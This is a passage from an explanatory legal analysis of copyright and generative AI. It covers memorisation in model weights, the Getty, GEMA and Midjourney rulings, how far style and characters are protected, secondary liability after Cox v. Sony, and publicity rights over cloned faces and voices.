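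Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. In the same model, Cooper and colleagues' test gave a result more than 300 times higher for *Harry Potter* than for *Sandman Slim*. A work's fame probably matters more than its medium.

### From output to copy

People who say that a model is a copy of the works it memorised reason roughly as follows:

1. A simple prompt, which doesn't itself contain the protected material, makes the model generate the work.
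2. The material must have come from somewhere, and the only place left is the weights. So the weights hold the work.
3. The law counts an object as a copy if people can perceive the work from it with the help of a machine. So the weights are a copy.

A model's reproduction of a work is evidence of memorisation only if it takes far fewer attempts than would be expected by chance. A program that plays random notes will eventually produce any given tune, but that does not make the program a copy of the tune.

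Developers usually dispute the second step. They say that weights record statistical patterns across all the training works, and that no place in the file holds a particular work. The size of the file partly supports them. Stable Diffusion's early versions took up about four gigabytes and trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, so they had room for only a few bytes per picture on average. But the average doesn't show how much of a particular work a model stores. The first Harry Potter book is under half a megabyte of text, and Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it has ample room for a few thousand famous books, though not for everything it trained on.

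The third step is legal, and Lemley and Cooper think that neither the US statute nor earlier cases settle it. Copyright law has never had to deal with something that might or might not produce a work when prompted. They expect American judges to look at function, and to find a copy of a particular work only if extracting it is straightforward. They don't like this result as policy, since a model's legality would depend on how hard someone has to try to extract a work. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients in the field by July 2026. Under the rule they predict, developers would still be liable for the most famous works.

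American judges have so far rejected the claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything it trained on, but they have not decided whether it is a copy of what it memorised. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup assumed that the models kept compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books and still held that training was fair use, because no infringing text had reached users. An American court may therefore find that a model contains copies without finding its developer liable for training it.

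### Getty v. Stability AI

The High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion on 4 November 2025. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for training on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty still relied on an older rule against importing an "infringing copy" into the country, which Parliament wrote with things like pirated books and records in mind. It argued that the model was such a copy and that Stability AI imported it by offering it for download in Britain.

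Judge Joanna Smith accepted that a file can count as an imported article, but held that a model which doesn't store or reproduce the photographs is not a copy of them.

The ruling resolves less about memorisation than it seems to, because Getty's argument didn't depend on the weights storing anything. Its lawyers maintained that a model is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have been an infringement, whatever it contains afterwards. The judge therefore never had to decide where a Getty photograph returned by a prompt had come from, and nobody tried to prove the first step of the argument above. A photographer whose picture was among Carlini and colleagues' 109 could have brought a stronger case, at least about the version those researchers tested.

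### GEMA v. OpenAI

A week later, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result on different evidence. GEMA, a society that licenses songs for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had supplied the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they asked for. The judges found that the lyrics were too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. They held that memorising the lyrics was reproduction under German law, even though the lyrics existed only as probabilities, because a computer could turn them back into text. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs.

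The argument that a trained model contains copies of the works is simplest to make for song lyrics. The prompt gave a song's title, the model returned the lyrics, and anyone could compare them with the original.

### GEMA v. Suno

The same chamber ruled on GEMA's second case on 31 July 2026. This case was harder because it concerned tunes. It involved six hits, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", and versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator. GEMA sued over the compositions, not the recordings. Suno admitted that it had trained on the songs.

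GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted Suno with the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated each prompt until they got a close match. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, this took 176 tries for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan", and 14, 12, 8 and 4 for the other four songs. GEMA documented the most strikingly similar outputs, according to *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

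Suno argued that the similarity came from GEMA's narrow prompts, that the weights contain only learned patterns, and that the user was responsible for any copy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the judges found the matches too long and complex to be accidental. They reasoned that the prompts gave no musical instructions and that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the result. They attributed the outputs to Suno because it had chosen the training data and designed the model. The firm expects the finding about prompts to be a main target on appeal.

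The judges also relied on how the generator works. Given the same prompt, the model calculates the same probabilities every time, and a separate step picks from them at random. GEMA's 176 attempts therefore all drew from the same set of probabilities, and the tune had to be in that set from the start. Training had split each recording into pieces of 10 to 50 milliseconds and discarded some of the detail. The judges compared this to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail and are still copies. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the generator, an MP3 plays the same song every time.

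Picking the best of 176 results gives the tester a little influence. The twelve notes in an octave can form 144 two-note sequences, so GEMA's selection helped about as much as dictating two notes of the melody. The other notes had to come from the model or from conventions that many songs share. To control for shared conventions, GEMA could have entered the lyrics of similar songs that Suno hadn't trained on and counted how often the real tune came out.

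The judges decided for themselves whether the tunes matched and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. They compared bass figures and upbeats, and considered whether replacing a major sixth with a minor one made a tune unrecognisable. Parties in music cases will often disagree about such comparisons, which are unnecessary for lyrics.

Suno also relied on the European exception for text and data mining. The chamber accepted that the exception covers converting recordings into a form that a machine can analyse. It held that memorisation goes further, because the model keeps the work and this serves no further analysis. If a developer can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. Suno would have lost this argument anyway, because it had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher and so lacked lawful access. Even if Suno complied with the AI Act, it would still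 need the owner's permission.

In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA's general counsel called the memorised works the tip of the iceberg. But the six songs are among the best known in Germany, and Cooper and colleagues' results for books suggest that little-known songs would be much harder to recover from a model. The judges also noted that not every model memorises its training data.

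### A German court on fair use

Suno trained its models in the United States, so the Munich judges had to decide whether American law allowed the training. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains that a German statute gives collecting societies the right to bring connected claims from abroad before one court. A record label doesn't have that right, and neither does a photographer suing alone, as Robert Kneschke did.

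The chamber went through the four fair use factors and found against Suno on all of them:

- Purpose: the model isn't transformative, because it generates copies of the songs it trained on.
- Nature: the songs are highly creative, and Suno used them for exactly that quality.
- Amount: Suno copied complete recordings. The judges accepted that it needed to, because fragments can't teach a model how a song develops over several minutes.
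- Market: the outputs can replace the originals as light music. The judges left it to Suno to prove otherwise.

The Munich court distinguished the American rulings for Anthropic and Meta because nobody in those cases had shown outputs close to the originals. That is a fair reading, and it is the part of the Munich ruling most likely to interest Judge Saylor, who is hearing the record labels' cases against Suno. The ruling doesn't bind him, and an American judge might give more weight to the overall purpose of a model trained on tens of millions of recordings than to the six songs in the Munich case, especially if Suno has since added filters.

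### One prompt in 176

The judges did some arithmetic on market harm. Suno's service had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024. If each of them had entered GEMA's prompt for "Atemlos" once, and one prompt in 176 produced a copy, there would have been about 12,600 copies:

2,210,000 ÷ 176 ≈ 12,557

The same calculation gives about 550,000 for the easiest song, at a rate of one in four. The chamber concluded that the effect on the market was significant at either rate.

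The calculation assumes that every visitor wants the same song and types in its complete lyrics, title and style, which hardly any of them would. It also treats a single test as a reliable rate. If one output in 176 was a match, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1 in 7,000 or several times higher than 1 in 176, so the total could be anything from about 300 copies to tens of thousands. The calculation also leaves out things that would raise the total, since visitors enter many prompts for many songs, and some of the results GEMA didn't document may have been recognisable too. The figure shows that rare matches add up on a popular service, but it isn't an estimate of how many copies Suno's customers made, and it is weak evidence of lost sales.

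The judges had a better reason for rejecting rarity as a defence. Under their reading of German law, the infringement is complete once the model holds the song on a server in Germany, no matter how often anyone extracts it.

GEMA claimed that Suno had made the songs available to the public, a right that requires people to be able to get a work whenever they choose. The judges rejected this claim because a user might need 176 attempts to get a song. But they found that offering the model infringed a broader right of communication to the public, which doesn't depend on when the user can get the work.

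### Orders and appeals

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training in the United States, to stop storing them in its model, to stop offering that model in Germany and to stop distributing the adaptations. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. Suno must also pay damages, in an amount not yet set, for three of the songs and the chorus of a fourth. A filter that blocks suspicious outputs wouldn't satisfy the order about storage, so Suno would have to remove the songs from the weights, which nobody can yet do reliably without retraining, or withdraw the model from Germany.

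None of the three rulings is the last word:

| Case | Medium | Was the model a copy? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Getty v. Stability AI* | Photographs | No | Before the Court of Appeal in London |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Lyrics | Yes | Before the Munich Higher Regional Court |
| *GEMA v. Suno* | Tunes | Yes | Open to appeal when the court ruled |

The Court of Appeal listed Getty's case for 10 November 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty is asking the judges to hold Stability AI liable for infringing its copyright in the UK. Because Getty dropped its claim about training, the appeal can't settle whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright. If Suno appeals, GEMA can still enforce the four orders while the appeal is pending, provided it puts up €150,000 in security for each.

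The Munich judges refused Suno's request to refer the questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. The Hungarian publisher's case against Google may not answer them either, since Advocate General Szpunar has advised the court to reject its hypothetical questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also describes some of his remarks on those hypothetical questions as provisional.

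Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that in one of those remarks Szpunar would not let the exception cover a developer who circumvents technical protection to collect works. That would leave Suno without a defence for its YouTube recordings, but it wouldn't resolve OpenAI's case, because OpenAI lost over memorised lyrics rather than circumvention. If the Court of Justice follows his advice and does not rule on training, the Munich appeal judges will have to decide that point themselves or refer it to the Court.

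## When an output is too close: styles, characters, melodies and prose

Few generated works match a training work as closely as ChatGPT's lyrics matched the songs in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Most resemble the originals more loosely, sharing a character, a colour scheme, a guitar sound or a way of building sentences. Whether an output infringes depends on what it shares, so a close imitation of a cartoon can be unlawful while a close imitation of a recording may be lawful.

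### Work, character, style and idea

A US copyright owner who sues over an output has to prove two things. The defendant copied from the work, which rules out coincidence, and the result is substantially similar to it in the parts that copyright protects. Judges therefore set aside whatever anyone may use and compare the rest. An output can take four kinds of thing from an artist:

- A work, meaning a particular picture, song or passage. Copying a recognisable part normally infringes unless a defence such as fair use applies.
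- A character. US copyright protects a distinctive character separately from any one scene. In a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, the appeal court for California required a character to have physical as well as conceptual qualities, to be recognisable wherever it appears, and to be especially distinctive. A picture of Darth Vader on a surfboard can infringe although no film contains that scene.
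- A style, which copyright leaves free.
- An idea, which it also leaves free.

Judges sometimes find it hard to separate a style from the work it appears in. In 1976 the illustrator Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover showing a few blocks of Manhattan as large as the rest of the world. Columbia Pictures later advertised a film with a similar poster. In 1987 a New York judge held that the studio could use the idea of a self-centred New Yorker's map, but had copied Steinberg's particular buildings, layout and lettering. He also counted the matching style against the studio, because style is "one ingredient" of expression. A similar style can support a claim that details were copied, but isn't enough by itself.

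### One prompt, four artists

Suppose a user asks four generators for something "in the style of" a living illustrator, a director, a band and a novelist, naming each one.

An illustrator works in dense ink hatching and muted greens, and has drawn the same fox in a yellow raincoat in a dozen picture books. An image generator may produce a harbour scene in green ink that her fans would take for hers. The image probably infringes if it repeats the composition of one of her harbour pictures, or if it includes the fox, even in a new scene.

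A film director likes symmetrical shots, pastel sets and deadpan actors. A generated clip can use all of these in a new story, but it can't include a character from the director's films, reproduce a scene shot by shot or borrow more than a trivial amount of dialogue. Even if it did, the director probably couldn't sue, because the production company usually owns the films.

For the band, the answer depends on which copyright is in question. Section 114(b) of the US copyright statute leaves soundalike recordings free by excluding any "independent fixation of other sounds" from the recording right, which Congress created in 1971 mainly to stop people from duplicating records and tapes. The generated song may therefore have the band's drum sound, guitar tone and production. Copyright won't stop it from imitating the singer's voice either, though the singer may have other rights in that voice.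 But the generated song may not use the band's melody or lyrics, which are covered by the copyright in the song. A solo piano version of the band's biggest hit infringes that copyright even though it sounds nothing like the band.

Congress wrote the statute with musicians in a studio in mind. A generator has learned from the recordings themselves, so a label might argue that an AI imitation isn't "independent", especially if the generator memorised the track. A developer would answer that the statute is about the sounds in the new recording, and that the generator made those from scratch.

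The limits of the composition right are unclear too. In 2018 the same California appeal court upheld a verdict that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and a dissenting judge objected that the decision let Gaye's family copyright a musical style. Two years later the court ruled for Led Zeppelin over "Stairway to Heaven" and stressed that anyone may use common musical building blocks.

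The novelist writes short sentences about a widowed detective in a fishing town. The text generator may produce short sentences about a fishing town, but it may not reproduce her passages or follow one of her plots in detail. Her detective is harder to judge, because readers know characters in prose only through description. In 1930, Judge Learned Hand wrote that if *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a close imitation of Sir Toby Belch might infringe, but any writer could invent a riotous knight who disturbs the household. Copyright protects more of a character when the author has developed it more fully.

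| Request | What the output may share | What it may not share without permission or a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Line, palette, mood, subject | A particular composition; a distinctive character |
| Film clip | Framing, pacing, lighting, genre | Characters, dialogue, a closely copied scene |
| Song | Genre, instruments, production, the sound of a performance | Melody, lyrics, or a piece of the actual recording |
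| Fiction | Tone, sentence rhythm, themes, stock figures | Passages, a detailed plot, a well-developed character |

These answers make visual characters the easiest thing to defend against a generator. A judge can recognise Bart Simpson at a glance, in any pose, and doesn't have to work out which frame the generator copied. Film studios own hundreds of such characters, but most illustrators and photographers own few or none, so an imitator can reproduce the style clients pay them for without copying anything that copyright protects.

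### Pastiche in Europe

European law also leaves style unprotected, and it gives imitators an extra defence. EU countries allow pastiche, and on 14 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice defined it in a dispute over two seconds of a 1977 Kraftwerk track that the producer Moses Pelham had looped in a 1997 song. TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche*, a post on a technology law blog, breaks the definition into four elements. The new work has to evoke an existing one, differ from it noticeably, use some of its protected characteristic elements, and engage with it in a recognisable artistic dialogue. Nobody has to prove that the maker intended a pastiche, as long as someone who knows the source would recognise it as one.

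That helps people who use generators, because a machine has no intentions to prove. On the blog's reading, a picture of "Superman as painted by Caspar David Friedrich" could qualify although it shows a protected character. An output that reproduces a memorised picture couldn't, because the court excluded hidden imitation, and neither could a generic fantasy landscape, because it isn't in dialogue with any existing work. A plain picture of Superman standing on a roof would probably fail too, because it isn't noticeably different from the comics. The use must also not interfere with the normal sale of the original, which could rule out large-scale commercial services.

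### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, the art-sharing site DeviantArt, and Runway. The artists allege that the companies copied their pictures for training, that the models contain copies, and that users can generate imitations by typing an artist's name.

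The artists' first complaint conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training picture. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of it in October 2023. The artists rewrote it, and in August 2024 he allowed the copyright claims to proceed, partly because Stability AI's then chief executive had said the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them.

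The artists also sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, which covers false endorsement as well as brand names. Midjourney's founder had posted a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles its generator could imitate. The statute may stop a company from using an artist's name in a way that makes customers think the artist approved, but it doesn't protect the artist's style.

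The companies deny wrongdoing. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the case continues on copyright claims against all four and the Lanham Act claims against Midjourney. The hearing that could decide the main issues without a trial is now set for 29 September 2027. Judge Orrick postponed it on 28 September and wrote that he did not expect to allow more delays. He will also decide then whether the artists can sue on behalf of others. He has not set a trial date.

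The artists rely on claims about training because of how the law treats outputs. Developers copied everyone's pictures in much the same way, so one ruling on training could cover thousands of artists. Claims over outputs would require a separate comparison for each picture, and most would fail because only the style matches. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to base covers for Sandra Brown's novels on the artist's work. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the artist had not shown substantial similarity.

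Photographers face the same difficulty. EVOX Productions, which licenses standardised pictures of cars, says that about 104,000 of them were in the LAION lists used to train Stable Diffusion. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that Stability argued, in its reply of 12 October, that EVOX's output claim seeks to protect a "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. Copyright covers a photographer's choices of light and angle as they appear in one picture, so an output that repeats a particular shot could infringe. EVOX would have a much weaker claim to every evenly lit car on a white background. The judge has not ruled, and the hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

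### Should copyright protect style?

For many artists, style is the main thing they have to sell. Before image generators, a client who wanted a poster in a certain style had to hire the illustrator who developed it, or someone who had spent years learning to imitate it. Human forgers have always existed, but the time each imitation took limited the damage. A generator can imitate a style in seconds. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024) collects artists' complaints about this. One artist wrote that the top Google result for McKernan's name in November 2023 was an AI-generated imitation. Ortiz told Congress that anyone could now instantly reproduce work that took a lifetime to refine.

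Some of these complaints go beyond style. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, gave the example of someone using AI to write the last two novels of George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*. A sequel uses Martin's characters and plot, which copyright already covers.

Opponents of protecting styles argue that every artist borrows. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Office that later artists need to be free to build on existing styles. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor, argued that a style is too abstract to own if people can identify it only by looking at several works together. Lawyers would also struggle to say where one style ends and another begins. If styles were protected, studios could own them too, since they often own what their employees make. Disney might claim a house style and sue a former animator who kept drawing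 in it.

The Office recommended against a new right in style, though it said it might reconsider if other laws prove inadequate. It pointed to trademark law, unfair competition and, for performers, the right of publicity. It also noted that training on an artist's own works in order to imitate them might support an infringement claim, which would concern the training rather than the output.

Adobe, which sells image-editing software, has proposed a narrower right against people who intentionally use AI to imitate a personal style for commercial gain. This answers much of the objection to protecting style, because a painter influenced by another painter would not be liable. A judge would still have to define the style, and proving intent might be difficult if the user never typed the artist's name. Some developers have restricted imitation without a law requiring it. OpenAI, for example, designed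 its DALL·E 3 image generator to refuse requests for the style of a living artist.

### Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The court has combined the cases. The characters in dispute include Yoda, Bart Simpson, Superman and Scooby-Doo. The complaint includes many side-by-side pictures, which help the studios because a judge can see without technical evidence that the pictures in each pair show the same character.

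The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement, by making and displaying the pictures itself, and of secondary infringement, by encouraging and profiting from its users' copying, according to a summary of the first complaint by the Center for Art Law, a New York non-profit. Subscribers pay $10 to $120 a month, and an "Explore" page on Midjourney's site displays selected results. Before suing, the studios asked Midjourney to reject certain prompts or screen its outputs. They say Midjourney already filtered violence and nudity but declined to filter their characters.

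Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes Midjourney's answer. The company says its model learns patterns and techniques from pictures, as an artist does, and makes new images from scratch at users' request. It says it can't police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to report problems. It also pleads fair use and "unclean hands", the defence that a plaintiff shouldn't win its case if it has behaved badly in the same matter.

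To support those defences, Midjourney demanded documents about the studios' own use of generative AI and every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried on Midjourney while preparing the complaint. On 15 June 2026 the magistrate judge granted part of the first request and refused the second.

The judge rejected the argument that the studios, by using similar AI themselves, admit that Midjourney's copying is transformative. But he thought the studios' consumer AI products might bear on the market for their characters and on industry practice. The studios therefore have to hand over documents, including any training data, about AI tools that produce images or videos of the works in the case for the public, but not documents about internal tools.

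The unused prompts were the lawyers' confidential preparation for the case, which US courts rarely make anyone disclose. Midjourney replied that its terms of service make prompts public by default. The judge said that the studios had not given up confidentiality by using the service, and that Midjourney could search its own records. He also thought there were too few unused prompts to distort damages, compared with tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The two sides were arranging to take a statistical sample of those subscriber prompts.

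The law professor Tushnet worries in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get an infringing output. The judges in *GEMA v. Suno* knew that one tune had taken 176 attempts. But the sample of real prompts should be better evidence than the lawyers' attempts, since it will show what ordinary customers ask for and get.

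Midjourney asked the trial judge to review the decision. According to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), the company argued that if the studios train models on other people's works, that is "powerful evidence" that the industry considers the practice fair. The studios' lead lawyer has called such demands a "fishing expedition".

PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that an order of 29 September requires Midjourney to copy all the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model, into storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person has to swear that nothing is missing. The studios built their case on outputs, but they will now be able to check which of their films Midjourney used for training.

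### Cox v. Sony and the July 2026 motion

In July, Midjourney asked for judgment on part of the secondary claim, relying on a new Supreme Court decision about the internet provider Cox Communications. Record companies had sued Cox for continuing to serve customers who shared music illegally. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox had received notice of more than 160,000 instances of such sharing. On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox, though two did not join the main opinion.

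*Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, a note by the law firm Sterne Kessler, explains that under the new rule a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intends them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve a customer the company knows is infringing isn't enough.

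The rule weakens the studios' complaint that Midjourney ignored their requests for filters. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that neither studio alleges it actively encouraged infringement. In August the studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They can point to Midjourney's Explore page as evidence of promotion. Judge John Kronstadt had not decided the motion by mid-October.

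The studios' suit against MiniMax may survive *Cox* more easily. MiniMax advertised its Hailuo video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket" and, the studios say, promoted its ability to copy famous characters. In 2005 the Supreme Court held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because it had promoted its software for copying films and music. The Court had cleared Sony in 1984 because its video recorders had plenty of lawful uses, though people could also use them to copy films.

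### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and clips of Marvel and Star Wars characters spread on social media within days. Disney accused the company of a "smash-and-grab". Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters demanding that it stop. The Motion Picture Association sent a cease-and-desist letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. The clips also imitated real actors, who have rights of their own.

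ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards, but gave no details. The association called for "far more than general statements" and asked for a written list of measures by 27 February. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) adds that Warner Bros. saw a familiar pattern in which AI companies use famous characters to attract attention, then add safeguards after lawyers write to them. OpenAI had done much the same with Sora 2 four months earlier. Adding a safeguard after launch can reduce future copies, but it also suggests that the company could have included it from the start.

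The association blamed ByteDance rather than users, saying that the company had reproduced and distributed the studios' works by training on them and launching without safeguards.

### Who makes the copy, the user or the company?

A developer who wants to shift responsibility to the user can argue as follows:

1. Only someone who chooses to make a copy infringes directly.
2. When a generator produces Yoda, the user makes that choice by typing the prompt.
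3. The company is liable for the user's copy only if it meant people to infringe.
4. The company meant no such thing.

The first premise comes from judges, as the statute says only that anyone who violates the owner's rights is an infringer. In 1995 a judge in California, worried about making the whole internet liable, added that there should be "some element of volition or causation". In 2008 an appeal court in New York extended this to a cable company that recorded programmes on its own equipment at customers' request, and held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. The Supreme Court ruled against the television streaming service Aereo in 2014 without mentioning volition, but several appeal courts, including the one covering California, have kept the requirement.

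Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026) objects that judges developed this rule when owners could fall back on secondary liability, which *Cox* has since narrowed. It would replace the button test with ordinary rules of causation, under which a company that designs and runs a system can share responsibility with the person who uses it. That would be fairer to owners, but a trial judge in Los Angeles has to follow the appeal court, so the change would have to come from a higher court.

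The second premise is the weakest. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* reports that Perplexity used it in its defence against *The New York Times*, in effect comparing itself to the cable company. Opponents say that a generator differs from a photocopier because a photocopier's customer brings the page. The National Law Review cites the Copyright Office's comparison of a prompter to someone who hires an artist. An artist who draws Mickey Mouse at a client's request is responsible for the drawing.

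Developers can partly rely on the cable case, since the cable company supplied the programmes and still won. But its customers chose a particular programme and got exactly that one. Someone who types "Yoda" makes a comparable choice, while someone who types "small, wise, green alien" and gets Yoda does not. In the second case, the company that trained the model seems to have made the choice. The sample of Midjourney prompts could show how often each happens.

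A judge could also treat a company's precautions as relevant. Goranin, in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, considers how they might affect the question of volition and proposes wording to guide juries. On that approach, a company that tries to block Yoda and occasionally fails would look more like the owner of a copying machine than a company that refused to block him would. If Midjourney copied films for training and picked images of protected characters for the Explore page, it made those choices itself, whatever a court decides about the images users generate.

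*Cox* supports the third premise, but only for contributory liability. A company can also be vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The studios could argue that Midjourney's subscriptions meet the first condition and its nudity filters meet the second. Midjourney would answer that recognising a naked body is easier than deciding whether a picture infringes, since a parody of Darth Vader may be lawful.

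Both kinds of secondary claim also require a user who infringed. In the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge dismissed the first version of the secondary claims in March 2025 because the publishers had not identified such a user. By then Anthropic had agreed to keep safeguards that stop Claude from reproducing the publishers' lyrics, which is simpler than recognising a character in any pose. The parties were still arguing over outputs in October 2026, when the judge complained at a hearing that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

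The fourth premise depends on the evidence about each company. MiniMax's advertising is evidence against it. Midjourney has no comparable slogan, and its generator has many lawful uses, so it is hard to describe as a service tailored to infringement.

Developers might also claim the legal protection that websites have for material their users post, provided the sites remove it when a copyright owner complains. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg disagreed about whether this protection covers AI generators. It fits YouTube better than Midjourney, because YouTube's users upload finished videos, while Midjourney makes the picture itself from a user's prompt.

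## Faces and voices

A performer who finds a convincing imitation of herself online usually can't sue for copyright infringement, because copyright covers only works that somebody has created and fixed in a lasting form. Her face is not a work that somebody created, and her voice, unlike a recording of it, is not fixed. The copyright in a portrait normally belongs to the photographer, not the sitter. In 2019, for example, a paparazzo sued the model Emily Ratajkowski for posting his photograph of her on Instagram.

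People whose faces or voices turn up in generated material rely on other kinds of law:

- The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the United States it is state law, and it varies a lot from one state to the next.
- Privacy law also protects people who have no fame to sell. In 1902 New York's highest court turned away Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 advertisements without asking. The legislature responded in 1903 by requiring written consent, and voice actors now use the same statute against AI companies. In Europe, data protection law covers recordings of an identifiable person.
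- Biometric law covers measurements that identify a body. Illinois has the strictest American version, a 2008 act under which a company needs written consent before it collects a fingerprint, face scan or voiceprint. Damages are $1,000 or $5,000, depending on how careless the company was.
- Consumer protection law stops companies from misleading their customers, for instance by selling a voice they have no right to sell.
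- Contracts can require consent and payment. After its 2023 strike SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, won terms that make film studios ask before they create a digital replica (a generated imitation of a real person). A contract binds only the people who signed it, so it can't stop a stranger with a laptop.

Union contracts don't always settle the matter between actors and producers either. German dubbing actors have been arguing with Netflix over a clause about AI training. The legal opinion *Gutachterliche Ueberpruefung des Gutachtens von Spitit Legal* (Wandtke, 2026), posted on the actors' union's website, covers what a performer's consent requires and whether a voice is biometric data.

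Biometric law applies when a company collects a voice, so a plaintiff may not need to show any output. A publicity claim usually depends on something that an audience can recognise.

### Recordings, soundalikes and clones

In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her manager refused. The agency, which had a licence for the song, hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Friends of Midler who heard the commercial thought she was the one singing.

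Bette Midler sued over a Ford commercial in which another singer imitated her voice, and *Midler v. Ford* reached the federal appeals court that covers California in 1988. She had no copyright claim, because the advertising agency had permission to use the song and hadn't used her recording. California's publicity statute didn't cover the imitation either, because the court read "voice" there to mean a person's actual voice. But the judges wrote that a voice is "as distinctive and personal as a face" and found a separate right in the state's judge-made law. Advertisers violate that right when they deliberately imitate the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

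A clone falls between the recording the agency avoided and the imitation it made. Nobody performs it, but the software needs recordings of the real person.

| | Who made the sounds | Copyright in a recording | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recording of the person | The person | Yes, though a label or client often owns it | Possible, but copyright law may displace it |
| A soundalike | Somebody else | No | In California, for a well-known voice imitated to sell something |
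| A clone | Software that has processed the person's recordings | Only over the copying that went into the clone | Yes, on the first ruling in New York |

The top row may look odd because someone who uses a singer's real voice can be safer from a publicity claim than someone who imitates it. In 2020 the appeals court in New York rejected the rapper 50 Cent's publicity claim over a rival's mixtape that included his voice. He didn't control the copyright in the recording, and the judges thought he was using publicity law to get round that.

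Outsiders often can't tell whether a synthetic voice is a soundalike or a clone. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, a ChatGPT voice that many people took for Scarlett Johansson's, after she complained. She had declined to voice the product, and OpenAI said it had hired another actress. David Greene, a former host on the US broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over the male voice in its NotebookLM podcasts. Google says the voice came from a paid actor. If Google is right, Greene's best precedent is probably *Midler*, and he would have to show that the company imitated him on purpose.

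### Lehrman v. Lovo

Lovo, a California start-up, sold subscriptions to software that reads scripts aloud. *Paul Lehrman, et al. v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), the main American ruling on cloned voices, sets out the allegations of the New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. As in the YouTube cases, the judge took the allegations as true for the time being.

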